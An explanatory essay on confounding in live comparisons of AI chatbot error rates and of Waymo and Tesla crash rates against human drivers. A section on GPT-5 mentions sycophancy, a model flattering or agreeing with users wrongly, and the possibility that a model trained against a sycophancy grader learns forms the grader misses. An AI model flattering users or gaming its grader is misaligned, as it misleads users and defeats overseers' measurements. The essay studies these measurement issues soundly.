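In a causal diagram, an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. For live error rates, the arrow of interest runs from the model to the error. A confounder has an arrow to the model and a path of one or more arrows to the error. A live chatbot has at least six likely confounders.

| | Effect on which model replies | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| User skill | Experienced users learn which model suits a task | They write clearer prompts |
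| Subscription tier | Paid plans offer more models and higher limits | Paying users bring different work |
| Task difficulty | Users and software send hard tasks to stronger models | Hard tasks fail more often |
| Browsing | Requests that need a web search may go to a different model | Searching can fix errors or introduce them |
| System instructions | Developers often revise them when they release a model | They change how the model replies |
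| Calendar time | New models replace old ones | News, holidays and deadlines change what people ask |

Some links between the model and the task mix are built into the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals that include measured correctness, so a model's past errors on one kind of question can affect which questions it gets next. Once users reach their usage limit, a smaller model answers them.

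Users' own choices can have a milder effect. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, found that people with paid accounts used Opus, the company's most capable class of model, for 55 percent of computing and mathematical tasks and 45 percent of educational ones (Anthropic, 2026).

The diagram also needs an arrow from the model to the tasks, because people bring new work to a model they think is better. Task difficulty therefore appears twice, as a confounder for work people would have brought anyway and as a mediator for work they bring because of the model. Browsing can also be a mediator if the model controls when to search. System instructions that arrive with a new model are part of the release when judging the product, but a confounder when judging the model alone.

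Adjusting for something that happens later in the conversation can create a bias. Suppose an analyst looks only at conversations of at least ten messages. Easy problems can take that long with a weak model, but only hard problems do with a strong one. The strong model's long conversations then involve harder problems on average, so it looks worse than it is.

### How fast the mix moves

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on personal accounts. A language model sorted the messages by topic and by whether they seemed to be part of someone's job, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers checked its judgements against human ones on public WildChat conversations. For Anthropic's Economic Index, Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue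 of what workers in each occupation do, and labels the conversation as work, coursework or personal. The data below on computing and educational tasks come from the January edition (Anthropic, 2026), and the data on coursework and personal use come from the March edition.

| Kind of use | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages: not for work | 53% (June 2024) | 73% (June 2025) |
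| ChatGPT messages: writing | 36% (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
| ChatGPT messages: seeking information | 14% (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
| ChatGPT messages: technical help | 12% (July 2024) | about 5% (July 2025) |
| Claude.ai conversations: computing and mathematical tasks | 40% (March 2025) | 34% (November 2025) |
| Claude.ai conversations: educational tasks | 9% (January 2025) | 15% (November 2025) |
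| Claude.ai conversations: coursework | 19% (November 2025) | 12% (February 2026) |
| Claude.ai conversations: personal use | 35% (November 2025) | 42% (February 2026) |

Such shifts change the crude error rate more for some kinds of error than for others. Suppose a model makes a factual error in 10 percent of its replies to people seeking information and in 2 percent of all other replies. The change in ChatGPT's mix over that year would have raised the crude rate from 3.1 to 3.9 percent, even if the model had stayed the same. If 10 percent of replies to technical questions also contained factual errors, the decline in technical help's share of usage would have offset most of the increase, and the rate would have risen only from 4.1 to 4.3 percent.

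The work sometimes gets easier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 between its November sample and the end of its February one, yet conversations on Claude.ai became slightly simpler. The average prompt required 11.9 years of education to understand, down from 12.2. Anthropic attributes this to coding moving to other products, more casual users signing up, and students in some countries being on holiday. These changes alone could have lowered a crude error rate for Claude.ai over those three months. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) similarly suggests that technical work is probably shifting to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the ChatGPT data exclude.

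OpenAI's *Signals individual data* extends the ChatGPT series to September 2026. The series began with 100,000 messages a month, which OpenAI classified using the same prompts as Chatterji and colleagues. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8 percent after ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out in April 2026. A better image tool led people to ask for more images, so this part of the task mix is a mediator.

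Most shifts are harder to classify. Chatterji and colleagues found that the move away from work came mainly from existing users changing what they did, not from new users with different interests, so comparing the same people before and after a release does not hold the tasks constant. They attribute the growth in messages per user partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering what existing models could do. Only the first is an effect of the release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that six months after signing up, people send 50 percent more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. Some of that would presumably happen even if the model never changed.

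### Better at the same tasks, or more errors for users

In the worked example of two model generations, a company's routing rules caused the whole shift to harder prompts. Suppose instead that the shift had two causes. The company gained a new client with demanding work, which would have happened whatever model it used, and staff who noticed the new model's skill started giving it problems they had previously handled themselves. Without the new model, the company's prompts in the second period would have been 60 percent easy, 28 percent medium and 12 percent hard. The error rates in each stratum are the same as before.

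| Model | Work | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | The original mix | 5.1% |
| Old | The mix that would have come anyway | 8.8% |
| New | The mix that would have come anyway | 5.3% |
| New | The mix that actually came | 9.7% |

The client's work adds 3.7 points, the better model takes away 3.5, and the work that staff newly entrust to it adds 4.4.

The analyst adjusts for task mix to find out whether the new model is better at the same tasks. The adjusted error rate is 8.8 percent for the old model and 5.3 percent for the new one, a 40 percent reduction. The unadjusted rates show whether users now encounter more errors. Users encountered 5.1 errors per 100 prompts before and encounter 9.7 now, and the extra errors take up their time whatever the cause.

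The release itself raised the error rate by 0.9 points, from 8.8 to 9.7 percent. This comparison adjusts for the client, who would have come anyway, but not for the harder work that the new model attracted. Adjusting for both would lead an analyst to conclude that the release had reduced errors, while adjusting for neither would attribute the client's effect on the error rate to the release.

A release that raises the error rate can still be worth having. Staff previously got no help with the problems they handled themselves, and the new model gets three-quarters of hard prompts right.

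In practice, the company has to estimate the 8.8 percent, because it never saw the old model do the work that would have come anyway. The designs below estimate it in different ways.

### Weighting by the chance of using each model

With nothing but logs, an analyst can estimate each conversation's probability of going to the new model, called its propensity score, from facts that were settled before the model replied. These include the user's plan, the kind of task and the day of the week. The analyst then weights each conversation by the inverse of the probability of getting the model it actually got. If e is the probability of the new model:

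weight of a conversation with the new model = 1 / e

weight of a conversation with the old model = 1 / (1 − e)

Anthropic's figures on model choice provide an example. On Claude.ai, people used Opus for 34 percent of tasks typical of software developers and 12 percent of those typical of tutors. Take 1,000 conversations of each kind, and suppose that every model fails on 20 percent of the coding tasks and 10 percent of the tutoring ones. Opus then fails on 68 of its 340 coding tasks and 12 of its 120 tutoring tasks, or 17.4 percent overall. The other models fail on 220 of their 1,540 tasks, or 14.3 percent. Opus looks worse, although it is exactly as good. Weighting corrects this:

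Opus = (68 / 0.34 + 12 / 0.12) / 2,000 = (200 + 100) / 2,000 = 15%

other models = (132 / 0.66 + 88 / 0.88) / 2,000 = (200 + 100) / 2,000 = 15%

With a single variable, this is direct standardization to the combined mix of all the models. The propensity score is more useful with dozens of variables, because it condenses them into one number. Analysts can also sort conversations into groups with similar scores and compare the models within each group.

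Both versions assume that the log contains every important confounder, that the estimated probabilities are accurate, and that each kind of conversation had a real chance of going to either model. A router can easily violate the last assumption. If it sends 99 percent of hard mathematics to the reasoning model, each of the fast model's few attempts counts 100 times, and those attempts may be unusual in ways that nobody recorded.

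Choosing what to adjust for is hard even with good data, as Anthropic's analysis of experienced users shows. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. Comparing people within the same narrowly defined task reduced the gap to about 3 points. Adding controls for the model, the type of use and the country raised it to about 4.

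Which estimate is best depends on the causal diagram. If early adopters always had the kind of work Claude does well, the task is a confounder and the estimate should adjust for it. If people learned from experience which tasks to bring and which model to pick, task and model choice are mediators, and adjusting for them removes part of the effect of experience. None of the three estimates accounts for people who had poor results and stopped using Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that their absence could make long-standing users look more successful than newcomers.

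Better records of AI use would help adjust comparisons between models. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes condensing each professional use of AI into eight standard fields, including the task, the level of risk and whether the expert overrode the AI's recommendation. Comparisons could be stratified by task, because the expert sets it before the model replies. The level of risk reflects how much harm a wrong answer could cause, not how likely one is, so it is unsuitable as a measure of difficulty. Adjustment would also require the user's plan and experience, and the reason the conversation went to that model. The paper is conceptual and leaves the study of links between these records and real outcomes to later work.

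### Randomized rollouts and GPT-5's sycophancy

A developer can avoid most of these problems by giving the new model to a random group of users while the rest keep the old one. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then have similar skills, plans and deadlines, and are also similar in ways that nobody measured. In the example above, the error rate would be about 8.8 percent in the group with the old model and about 9.7 percent in the group with the new one. The old model's group also shows the task mix that would have occurred without the new model. Applying the new model's stratum error rates to that mix gives 5.3 percent, though this step relies on the strata again, because users chose their tasks after the random assignment.

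If the developer randomly assigns each conversation, rather than each user, to a model, people never know which model will reply. They can't save their hard problems for the better one, so the test comes closer to comparing the models on the same tasks. Assigning users lets them adapt to their model, provided the test lasts long enough, so the results include the effects of that adaptation. In both cases the developer has to count everyone in their originally assigned group, even those who switched back, and has to assume that neither group influences the other, for instance by sharing prompts.

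OpenAI used live tests to measure sycophancy in GPT-5, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update in spring 2025 because it was sycophantic. A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main, GPT-5's fast model, with the most recent GPT-4o in early A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users, normally at random. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with gpt-5-main among free users and 75 percent less common among paid users. Because OpenAI reported the two groups separately, a difference in the share of paying users can't distort either figure.

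A test on a fixed set of messages gave a similar result, with the sycophancy score falling 64 percent, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. Both models answered the same messages in this test, but OpenAI had picked ones that could provoke a bad response. The live replies came from ordinary use, though the conversations were not identical. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence of a large improvement.

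The exact size of the live improvement is less certain. OpenAI calls the measurement preliminary and does not report how it assigned users, how many replies it sampled or a margin of error. If equal samples from free users had contained 100 sycophantic replies by GPT-4o and 31 by gpt-5-main, the 95 percent interval for the fall would run from 54 to 79 percent. In that case, chance could easily explain the difference between free and paid users.

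The router could also have affected the result. If it was active during the tests, some conversations in the GPT-5 group went to the reasoning model, and the gpt-5-main sample left them out. GPT-4o's sample would have had no such gap, so the two sets of replies would not be comparable even with random assignment. Counting every reply in the GPT-5 group, whichever model wrote it, would solve this. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If OpenAI graded the live replies in much the same way, part of the fall could come from the model learning forms of sycophancy that the grader doesn't detect.

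The figures are also rates per reply, not per user. Suppose users of an old model receive 10 replies each, 2 percent of them sycophantic, and users of a new model receive 25 each, 1 percent of them sycophantic. The rate per reply halves, but the average number of sycophantic replies per user rises from 0.2 to 0.25. An early test is unlikely to capture much of this effect, because people's habits take months to change.

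### Comparing before and after a switch

Many releases reach everyone at once, so the obvious approach is to compare error rates in the days before and after. This comparison assumes that nothing else affecting errors changed at the same time and that any earlier trend would have continued.

The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) shows how quickly the task mix can change with the calendar. About 35 percent of conversations in chat and in Cowork, an agent product, are personal on weekdays, compared with just under 50 percent at weekends. If 4 percent of personal conversations and 8 percent of others contained an error, the crude error rate would be 6.6 percent on weekdays and 6.0 percent at weekends. A model released on a Friday evening would then appear to cut errors by 9 percent even if it were no better than the previous one. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline,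 questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Comparing whole weeks removes the weekend effect but does not correct for seasonal changes like this one.

Trends can also reverse. The share of Claude.ai conversations in which people handed over a task with little back-and-forth rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively. It also released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the model's effects with those of the new features. Some of the movement may also reflect the choice of week, since each figure came from only seven days of conversations. Anthropic has since switched to continuous sampling.

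Comparison with a group that kept the old model makes the estimate more credible. Suppose the error rate in a chat product falls from 6.0 to 5.0 percent in the week of a switch, while the rate among business customers who stay on the old model falls from 4.0 to 3.6 percent. Subtracting the business customers' 0.4-point drop from the chat product's 1.0-point drop leaves a reduction of 0.6 percentage points attributed to the new model. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups' error rates would have changed by the same amount without the switch, which is doubtful if, for example, only one group includes students.

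A comparison over a few days mostly reflects the model's skill on familiar tasks, because people hardly change what they ask that quickly. Over several months, the comparison also includes the new work that the model attracts, but it mixes this with the effects of everything else that changed in that time. Error rates drift about as much within a single deployment as they typically change between models.

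### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

No log records everything, so it helps to know how much an unmeasured confounder could matter. Tyler VanderWeele and the statistician Peng Ding proposed a measure of this in 2017, the E-value. Suppose a hidden factor is B times as common in one model's conversations as in the other's and makes an error D times as likely. The most it can distort the ratio of the two error rates is

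largest distortion = B × D / (B + D − 1)

Setting B and D equal and solving for the value at which the distortion matches the observed risk ratio, RR, gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. If one model's error rate is twice the other's, the E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4. To explain away the whole difference, a hidden factor would have to be 3.4 times as common with the worse-looking model and make errors 3.4 times as likely, beyond the effects of the confounders already in the adjustment. A factor that was only 2.5 times as common would have to make errors 6 times as likely.

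If OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 had come from a comparison without random assignment, the 69 percent fall among free users (a ratio of 0.31, or 3.2 when inverted) would have an E-value of 5.9, and the 75 percent fall would have an E-value of 7.5. Confounding would have to distort the rate 3.2-fold to account for the whole 69 percent fall. The largest effect Williams and colleagues measured when they ran GPT-5.4 on old and new conversations was smaller, about 2.5-fold, although they were studying other kinds of misbehaviour. A stricter test applies the formula to the end of the interval nearest 1, which lowers the E-value from 5.9 to 3.7 for the hypothetical sample of 100 and 31 sycophantic replies.

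How reassuring an E-value is depends on how strong the likely confounders are, and task difficulty can be a very strong one. In the example of two model generations, the new model's crude error rate was 1.9 times the old one's, which has an E-value of 3.2. Hard prompts were 6 times as common in the new model's work as in the old one's, and at least 20 times as likely to go wrong as easy ones. This was more than enough to explain the higher error rate, and adjusting for difficulty reversed the result. An E-value of 3 or 4 is therefore not very reassuring when nobody has recorded how hard the tasks were.

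Confounding can explain small differences even more easily. Anthropic reports that experienced users have a 10 percent higher success rate than newer ones. The E-value for that ratio is about 1.4, so a modest difference in technical background between early and late adopters could account for the whole gap.

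## Self-driving cars and human drivers on different roads

Researchers comparing chatbots in live use are missing records, especially of how hard each task was. Road-safety researchers are better placed. They can measure exposure in miles, and human and driverless cars use the same streets. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. This gives a fuller count than databases built from news stories, which match California's official record poorly. States keep police records of human crashes by location, and traffic surveys estimate how far people drive on each road. A researcher can therefore calculate the human crash rate for a single neighbourhood and apply it to a driverless fleet's miles there.

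Most of this work concerns Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in more than ten US cities. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a road-safety institute that insurers fund. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

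### From police reports to a human crash rate

The basic measure is the number of a fleet's vehicles that crash per million miles driven. Waymo's figures to June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Its cars had about 183 crashes in which someone was hurt, regardless of fault, or 0.67 per million miles. The human rate used for comparison, which takes several steps to calculate, is 3.77 per million miles.

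Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues built the original benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023). They work for Waymo, as do several other researchers in this field. Their method includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, which leaves out freeways. This is restriction rather than standardization, because it drops strata in which the driverless cars have no record.

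The two rates must also measure the same thing. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet's crash rate includes every crash involving one of its cars, so it should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. If it were compared with the human rate for crashes, a fleet exactly as safe as the average human driver would look almost twice as dangerous.

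Crashes need to be compared at the same severity because Waymo reports events that few people would. In 41 percent of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo therefore focuses on outcomes that can be identified fairly well in both its own records and those for human drivers: any injury, a deployed airbag, and a serious injury or death.

Even injury crashes often go unrecorded when people are driving. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32 percent of them, so the injury comparison scales the human rate up:

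corrected human rate = police-reported rate / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.47 × police-reported rate

This corrects for reporting propensity and involves neither kind of standardization. It greatly increases the number of crashes Waymo says it prevented. At the corrected human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about 1,024 injury crashes, 841 more than Waymo had. Without the correction, the expected number is about 696 and the difference about 513. Waymo announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. It said "at least" to allow for crashes that hurt several people, but 841 is not a lower limit on the crashes prevented.

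The percentage reduction changes less, from 74 percent without the correction to 82 percent with it. But the correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

### Moving the human miles to Waymo's streets

A taxi fleet spends more of its time than the average driver does in busy commercial districts, where people crash more often. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for this by dividing each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. It calculates the human crash rate in each cell, then averages these rates, weighting each by the miles Waymo drove in that cell.

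The study used data on human crashes from 2022 and on 21.9 million Waymo miles driven up to June 2024. In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. In Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, it raised the rate from 4.31 to 4.91. The table gives the adjusted rate divided by the unadjusted one, with 90 percent intervals.

| Crash severity | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
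|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 (1.35 to 1.41) | 1.14 (1.13 to 1.16) | 1.21 (1.18 to 1.24) |
| Any injury | 1.38 (1.34 to 1.42) | 1.19 (1.16 to 1.22) | 1.34 (1.30 to 1.37) |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 (1.32 to 1.65) | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.28) | 0.99 (0.91 to 1.07) |
| Death | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.34) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) | 0.93 (0.72 to 1.15) |

The adjusted human rate is a directly standardized rate, with Waymo's miles as the standard mix. Multiplying it by Waymo's total miles gives the expected number of crashes, and comparing that with Waymo's actual number is indirect standardization. Direct and indirect standardization are the same calculation here, as in the example of two model generations.

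The calculation estimates what would have happened if human drivers had driven Waymo's miles. Estimating what would happen if driverless cars took over all of a city's traffic would require the reverse, applying Waymo's crash rate in each cell to the human miles. This would be direct standardization of Waymo's record, but with 183 injury crashes spread over five metropolitan areas, there are far too few crashes in each cell to do it. It would also fail for lack of overlap in Los Angeles and Maricopa counties, because Waymo's miles covered only parts of each.

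The adjustment has to be recalculated as the service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district where people crash less often than in the rest of the city, so the adjustment multiplier was below 1. It rose above 1 as the cars moved into the busier north-east. The unadjusted crash rate would have risen over those months even if the cars drove no better or worse than before.

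Two generations of Waymo vehicle show the same effect. The older Chrysler Pacificas drove only in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and had a multiplier of 1.01 for police-reported crashes. The Jaguars that replaced them also served the city centre and had a multiplier of 1.14. If both fleets had driven equally well relative to people in the same places, the Jaguars' crude crash rate would have been about 13 percent higher.

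### Late nights and weekends

Time of day raises the same problem. Chen and colleagues had hourly human mileage only for San Francisco in 2016. The last column of the table below gives human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes relative to the average for the whole day.

| | Waymo's miles | Human miles | Relative human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
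| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the relative rates by Waymo's miles gives

0.056 × 1.31 + 0.090 × 0.66 + 0.157 × 0.96 + 0.292 × 0.99 + 0.405 × 1.25 ≈ 1.08

Chen and colleagues report 1.07, and the small difference is presumably due to rounding. So adjusting for the hours Waymo drives raised the human rate by much less than adjusting for the streets it uses. But the time windows are wide, and the last one combines early evening with the hours when bars close, which probably hides part of the effect.

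In a later study with better data, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used commercial traffic records to adjust for place, hour and day of the week together, over 127 million Waymo miles to September 2025. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends, depending on the place and the severity. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that 1.5 percent of human miles are driven overnight, and that Waymo's share is four times as large.

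Adjusting for both place and time raised the human crash rate by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. Waymo's rate was 82 percent lower than the adjusted human rate for injury crashes (95 percent interval 77 to 88), 86 percent lower for airbag crashes (80 to 93) and 90 percent lower for serious or fatal crashes (78 to 100). The range of factors implies that, without the adjustments, Waymo's injury crash rate would still have been 69 to 75 percent lower than the human rate.

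### The figures to June 2026

Waymo's regular safety figures still adjust for place but not for time. The next two tables give its published rates. The counts, and the intervals in the first table, are calculated from the published rates, percentages and mileage.

| | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rates | Waymo, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
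| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99) |

The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact. People drive billions of miles in these cities, so chance has little effect on the human rate, but the intervals also leave out uncertainty about the 32 percent correction. The airbag figures are a useful check because they show the same reduction without that correction.

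The human injury rate is 5.6 times Waymo's. This gives an E-value of 10.7, so an unmeasured confounder would have to be very strong to explain the difference.

The size of the reduction varies a great deal between cities.

| Injury crashes | Miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
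| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies little from city to city, while the human rate varies more than threefold. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of the miles but 54 percent of the expected crashes, so it heavily influences the total. The 82 percent figure could fall as Waymo expands into places like Los Angeles, even if its cars drive as well as before in each city.

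Human drivers in San Francisco have 3.4 times Phoenix's rate of injury crashes but only 1.5 times its rate of airbag crashes. This may be because more people walk and cycle in San Francisco, and a car can injure them without setting off its airbags. Or San Francisco's police may record minor injuries more completely, in which case the national correction makes the expected number too high in the city that most affects the result. The reduction in San Francisco is 84 percent for airbag crashes, compared with 90 percent for injury crashes.

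Kusano and colleagues at Waymo had earlier compared eleven types of crash separately, using data from 56.7 million miles of driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The reduction is also largest there in the newest data, with 15 injury crashes against 404 expected. It is smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected.

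Waymo has about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as expected, but they make up 48 percent of its injury crashes, compared with 17 percent of the expected ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares shares like these so that it can include companies that publish no mileage. Shares can show that one company's crashes differ in kind, but not whether they are more or less frequent.

### An outside check on company data

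Most of these studies come from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Waymo says that journals have peer-reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the crash identifiers, miles and cell weights and redo the calculation. These checks guard against arithmetic mistakes more than against a favourable choice of method, so an independent study is stronger evidence.

In a study published in July 2026, IIHS researchers adjusted for under-reporting by reading the reports from driverless companies and keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about, rather than by scaling up the number of human crashes. Of 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 with the automation engaged, 22 percent qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places and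 years. By the usual formula for counts, the 95 percent interval for that reduction is about 59 to 75 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The pattern across cities is quite different, though. IIHS found 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the numbers were small. Where the cars drove may partly explain the San Francisco result. If the human rate was a plain average for the whole city, multiplying it by the 1.38 that Chen and colleagues found would turn the 35 percent reduction into 53 percent. The same adjustment would hardly matter if the difference were fivefold. Californian police forces also under-record crashes without injuries, and some don't record them at all, which makes human drivers look better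 than they are.

IIHS is independent of Waymo, but the crash reports and mileage in its study come from the company. The mileage would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Waymo's 183 injury crashes would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, has also worked with Waymo staff, co-authoring recommendations for such comparisons in *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025).

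### Fatal crashes

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that catastrophic crashes are too rare in the data to support conclusions. Waymo agrees when it comes to deaths alone, and doesn't publish a separate comparison for them. If human drivers on these roads had one fatal crash per 50 million miles, we would expect 5.4 in Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had 3, the 95 percent interval for that count would run from 0.6 to 8.8, so the cars could be much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous.

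Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries to get a usable number. The combined reduction of 95 percent is based on 3 crashes, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the police report. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90 percent. But that reduction may not apply to deaths alone, because a driverless car might prevent most serious crashes and still cause an unusual kind of fatal one.

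In the meantime, Waymo's researchers have published human fatal-crash rates for the 50 most populous US urban areas, to set a standard before the results are in. A national average would be a poor standard because rates vary so much between cities. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston.

### Newer cars, sober drivers and remote help

Waymo's cars are newer than most, and newer cars have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that tested whether this explains Waymo's lower rate of liability insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall. Compared with only the latest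 generation of human-driven vehicles, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer. These figures imply that human drivers in the newest cars had roughly 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, so vehicle age explains little of Waymo's advantage.

Which human drivers to include in the comparison is harder to agree on. The human rate includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo defends including them because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and because nobody knows how many miles unimpaired people drive. This is the right comparison for a city's total number of injuries, but it doesn't measure how much safer a Waymo would be than a careful, sober driver.

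Adjusting for time of day makes this more pronounced, because part of the danger at 2 am comes from the people on the road and not from the dark. A sober person who drives home at that hour can still be hit by a drunk driver, but is less likely than a drunk driver to cause a crash. Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, and found that Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than the Uber drivers and its rival Cruise had many more. Although Waymo had only about a million driverless miles there and Cruise about three-quarters of a million, the contrast is a reason not to use one pooled crash rate for "driverless cars".

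The 271.3 million miles exclude trips with a safety driver at the wheel, but a Waymo car in a confusing situation can send a remote worker a request for information. The crash rate therefore describes the whole service, including its remote staff. Passengers and pedestrians want to know that rate, but it would be a poor estimate of the crash rate for the software alone, or for a future service with far fewer remote workers per car.

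Waymo's cars sometimes drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Waymo says that the injury count includes everyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty cars account for little of the difference in injuries.

### New roads, new cities, new software

The analysts Quartz cites also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Adjustment can't resolve this objection, because a weighted average gives no information about strata with no data. The published figures don't include Houston or Dallas, where Waymo has opened to the public, or London or Munich, where it plans services.

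Self-driving cars' freeway miles should be compared with a separate human rate for freeways. Across the 50 urban areas, surface streets have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile as freeways. A fleet that was exactly as safe as human drivers on both kinds of road, and drove 30 percent of its miles on freeways, would have an expected fatal-crash rate of 0.7 + 0.3 / 2.3 ≈ 0.83 times the human rate for surface streets. If it were compared with that rate alone, it would seem 17 percent safer than human drivers. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have calculated separate human rates for the two kinds of road in four states, and Waymo plans to report the two separately once it has enough freeway miles.

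Expansion could also raise the total number of crashes if cheap rides lead to more driving. Waymo argues that overall mileage would have to grow by more than 80 percent for that to happen, but the threshold depends on how much human driving its cars replace. At current rates, injury crashes would increase only if more than 5.6 driverless miles replaced each human mile.

A last difficulty is that the 271.3 million miles combine years of software releases. Waymo says that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting it would make the results less certain. Both points are fair, but the second is weaker now that Waymo has more data. It drove about 92 million miles in its four largest service areas in the first half of 2026 alone. Suppose its injury rate had been 0.60 per million miles until then and 0.82 since. The combined rate would be 0.67, which would hide the rise of more than a third.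 With about 108 crashes in the earlier period and 75 in the later one, the increase would be just large enough to detect if the periods were compared. To investigate whether the software had become worse or the streets harder, an analyst would then have to reweight the human rates separately for each period.

### Tesla's miles with and without Autopilot

Tesla's published comparison omits most of these adjustments. Its Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla has reported its cars' average miles per crash with Autopilot engaged and without it. The comparison favours Autopilot, but people use it mostly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent per mile anyway.

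Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted Tesla's figures for the difference in roads. Noah Goodall is a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council. The crude crash rate was 43 percent lower with Autopilot. After adjustment for freeway driving it was 10 percent lower. As ratios:

0.57 (crude) ≈ 0.90 (adjusted) × 0.63 (road mix)

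The difference in roads alone would have cut the rate by about 37 percent, so it accounts for most of the apparent benefit.

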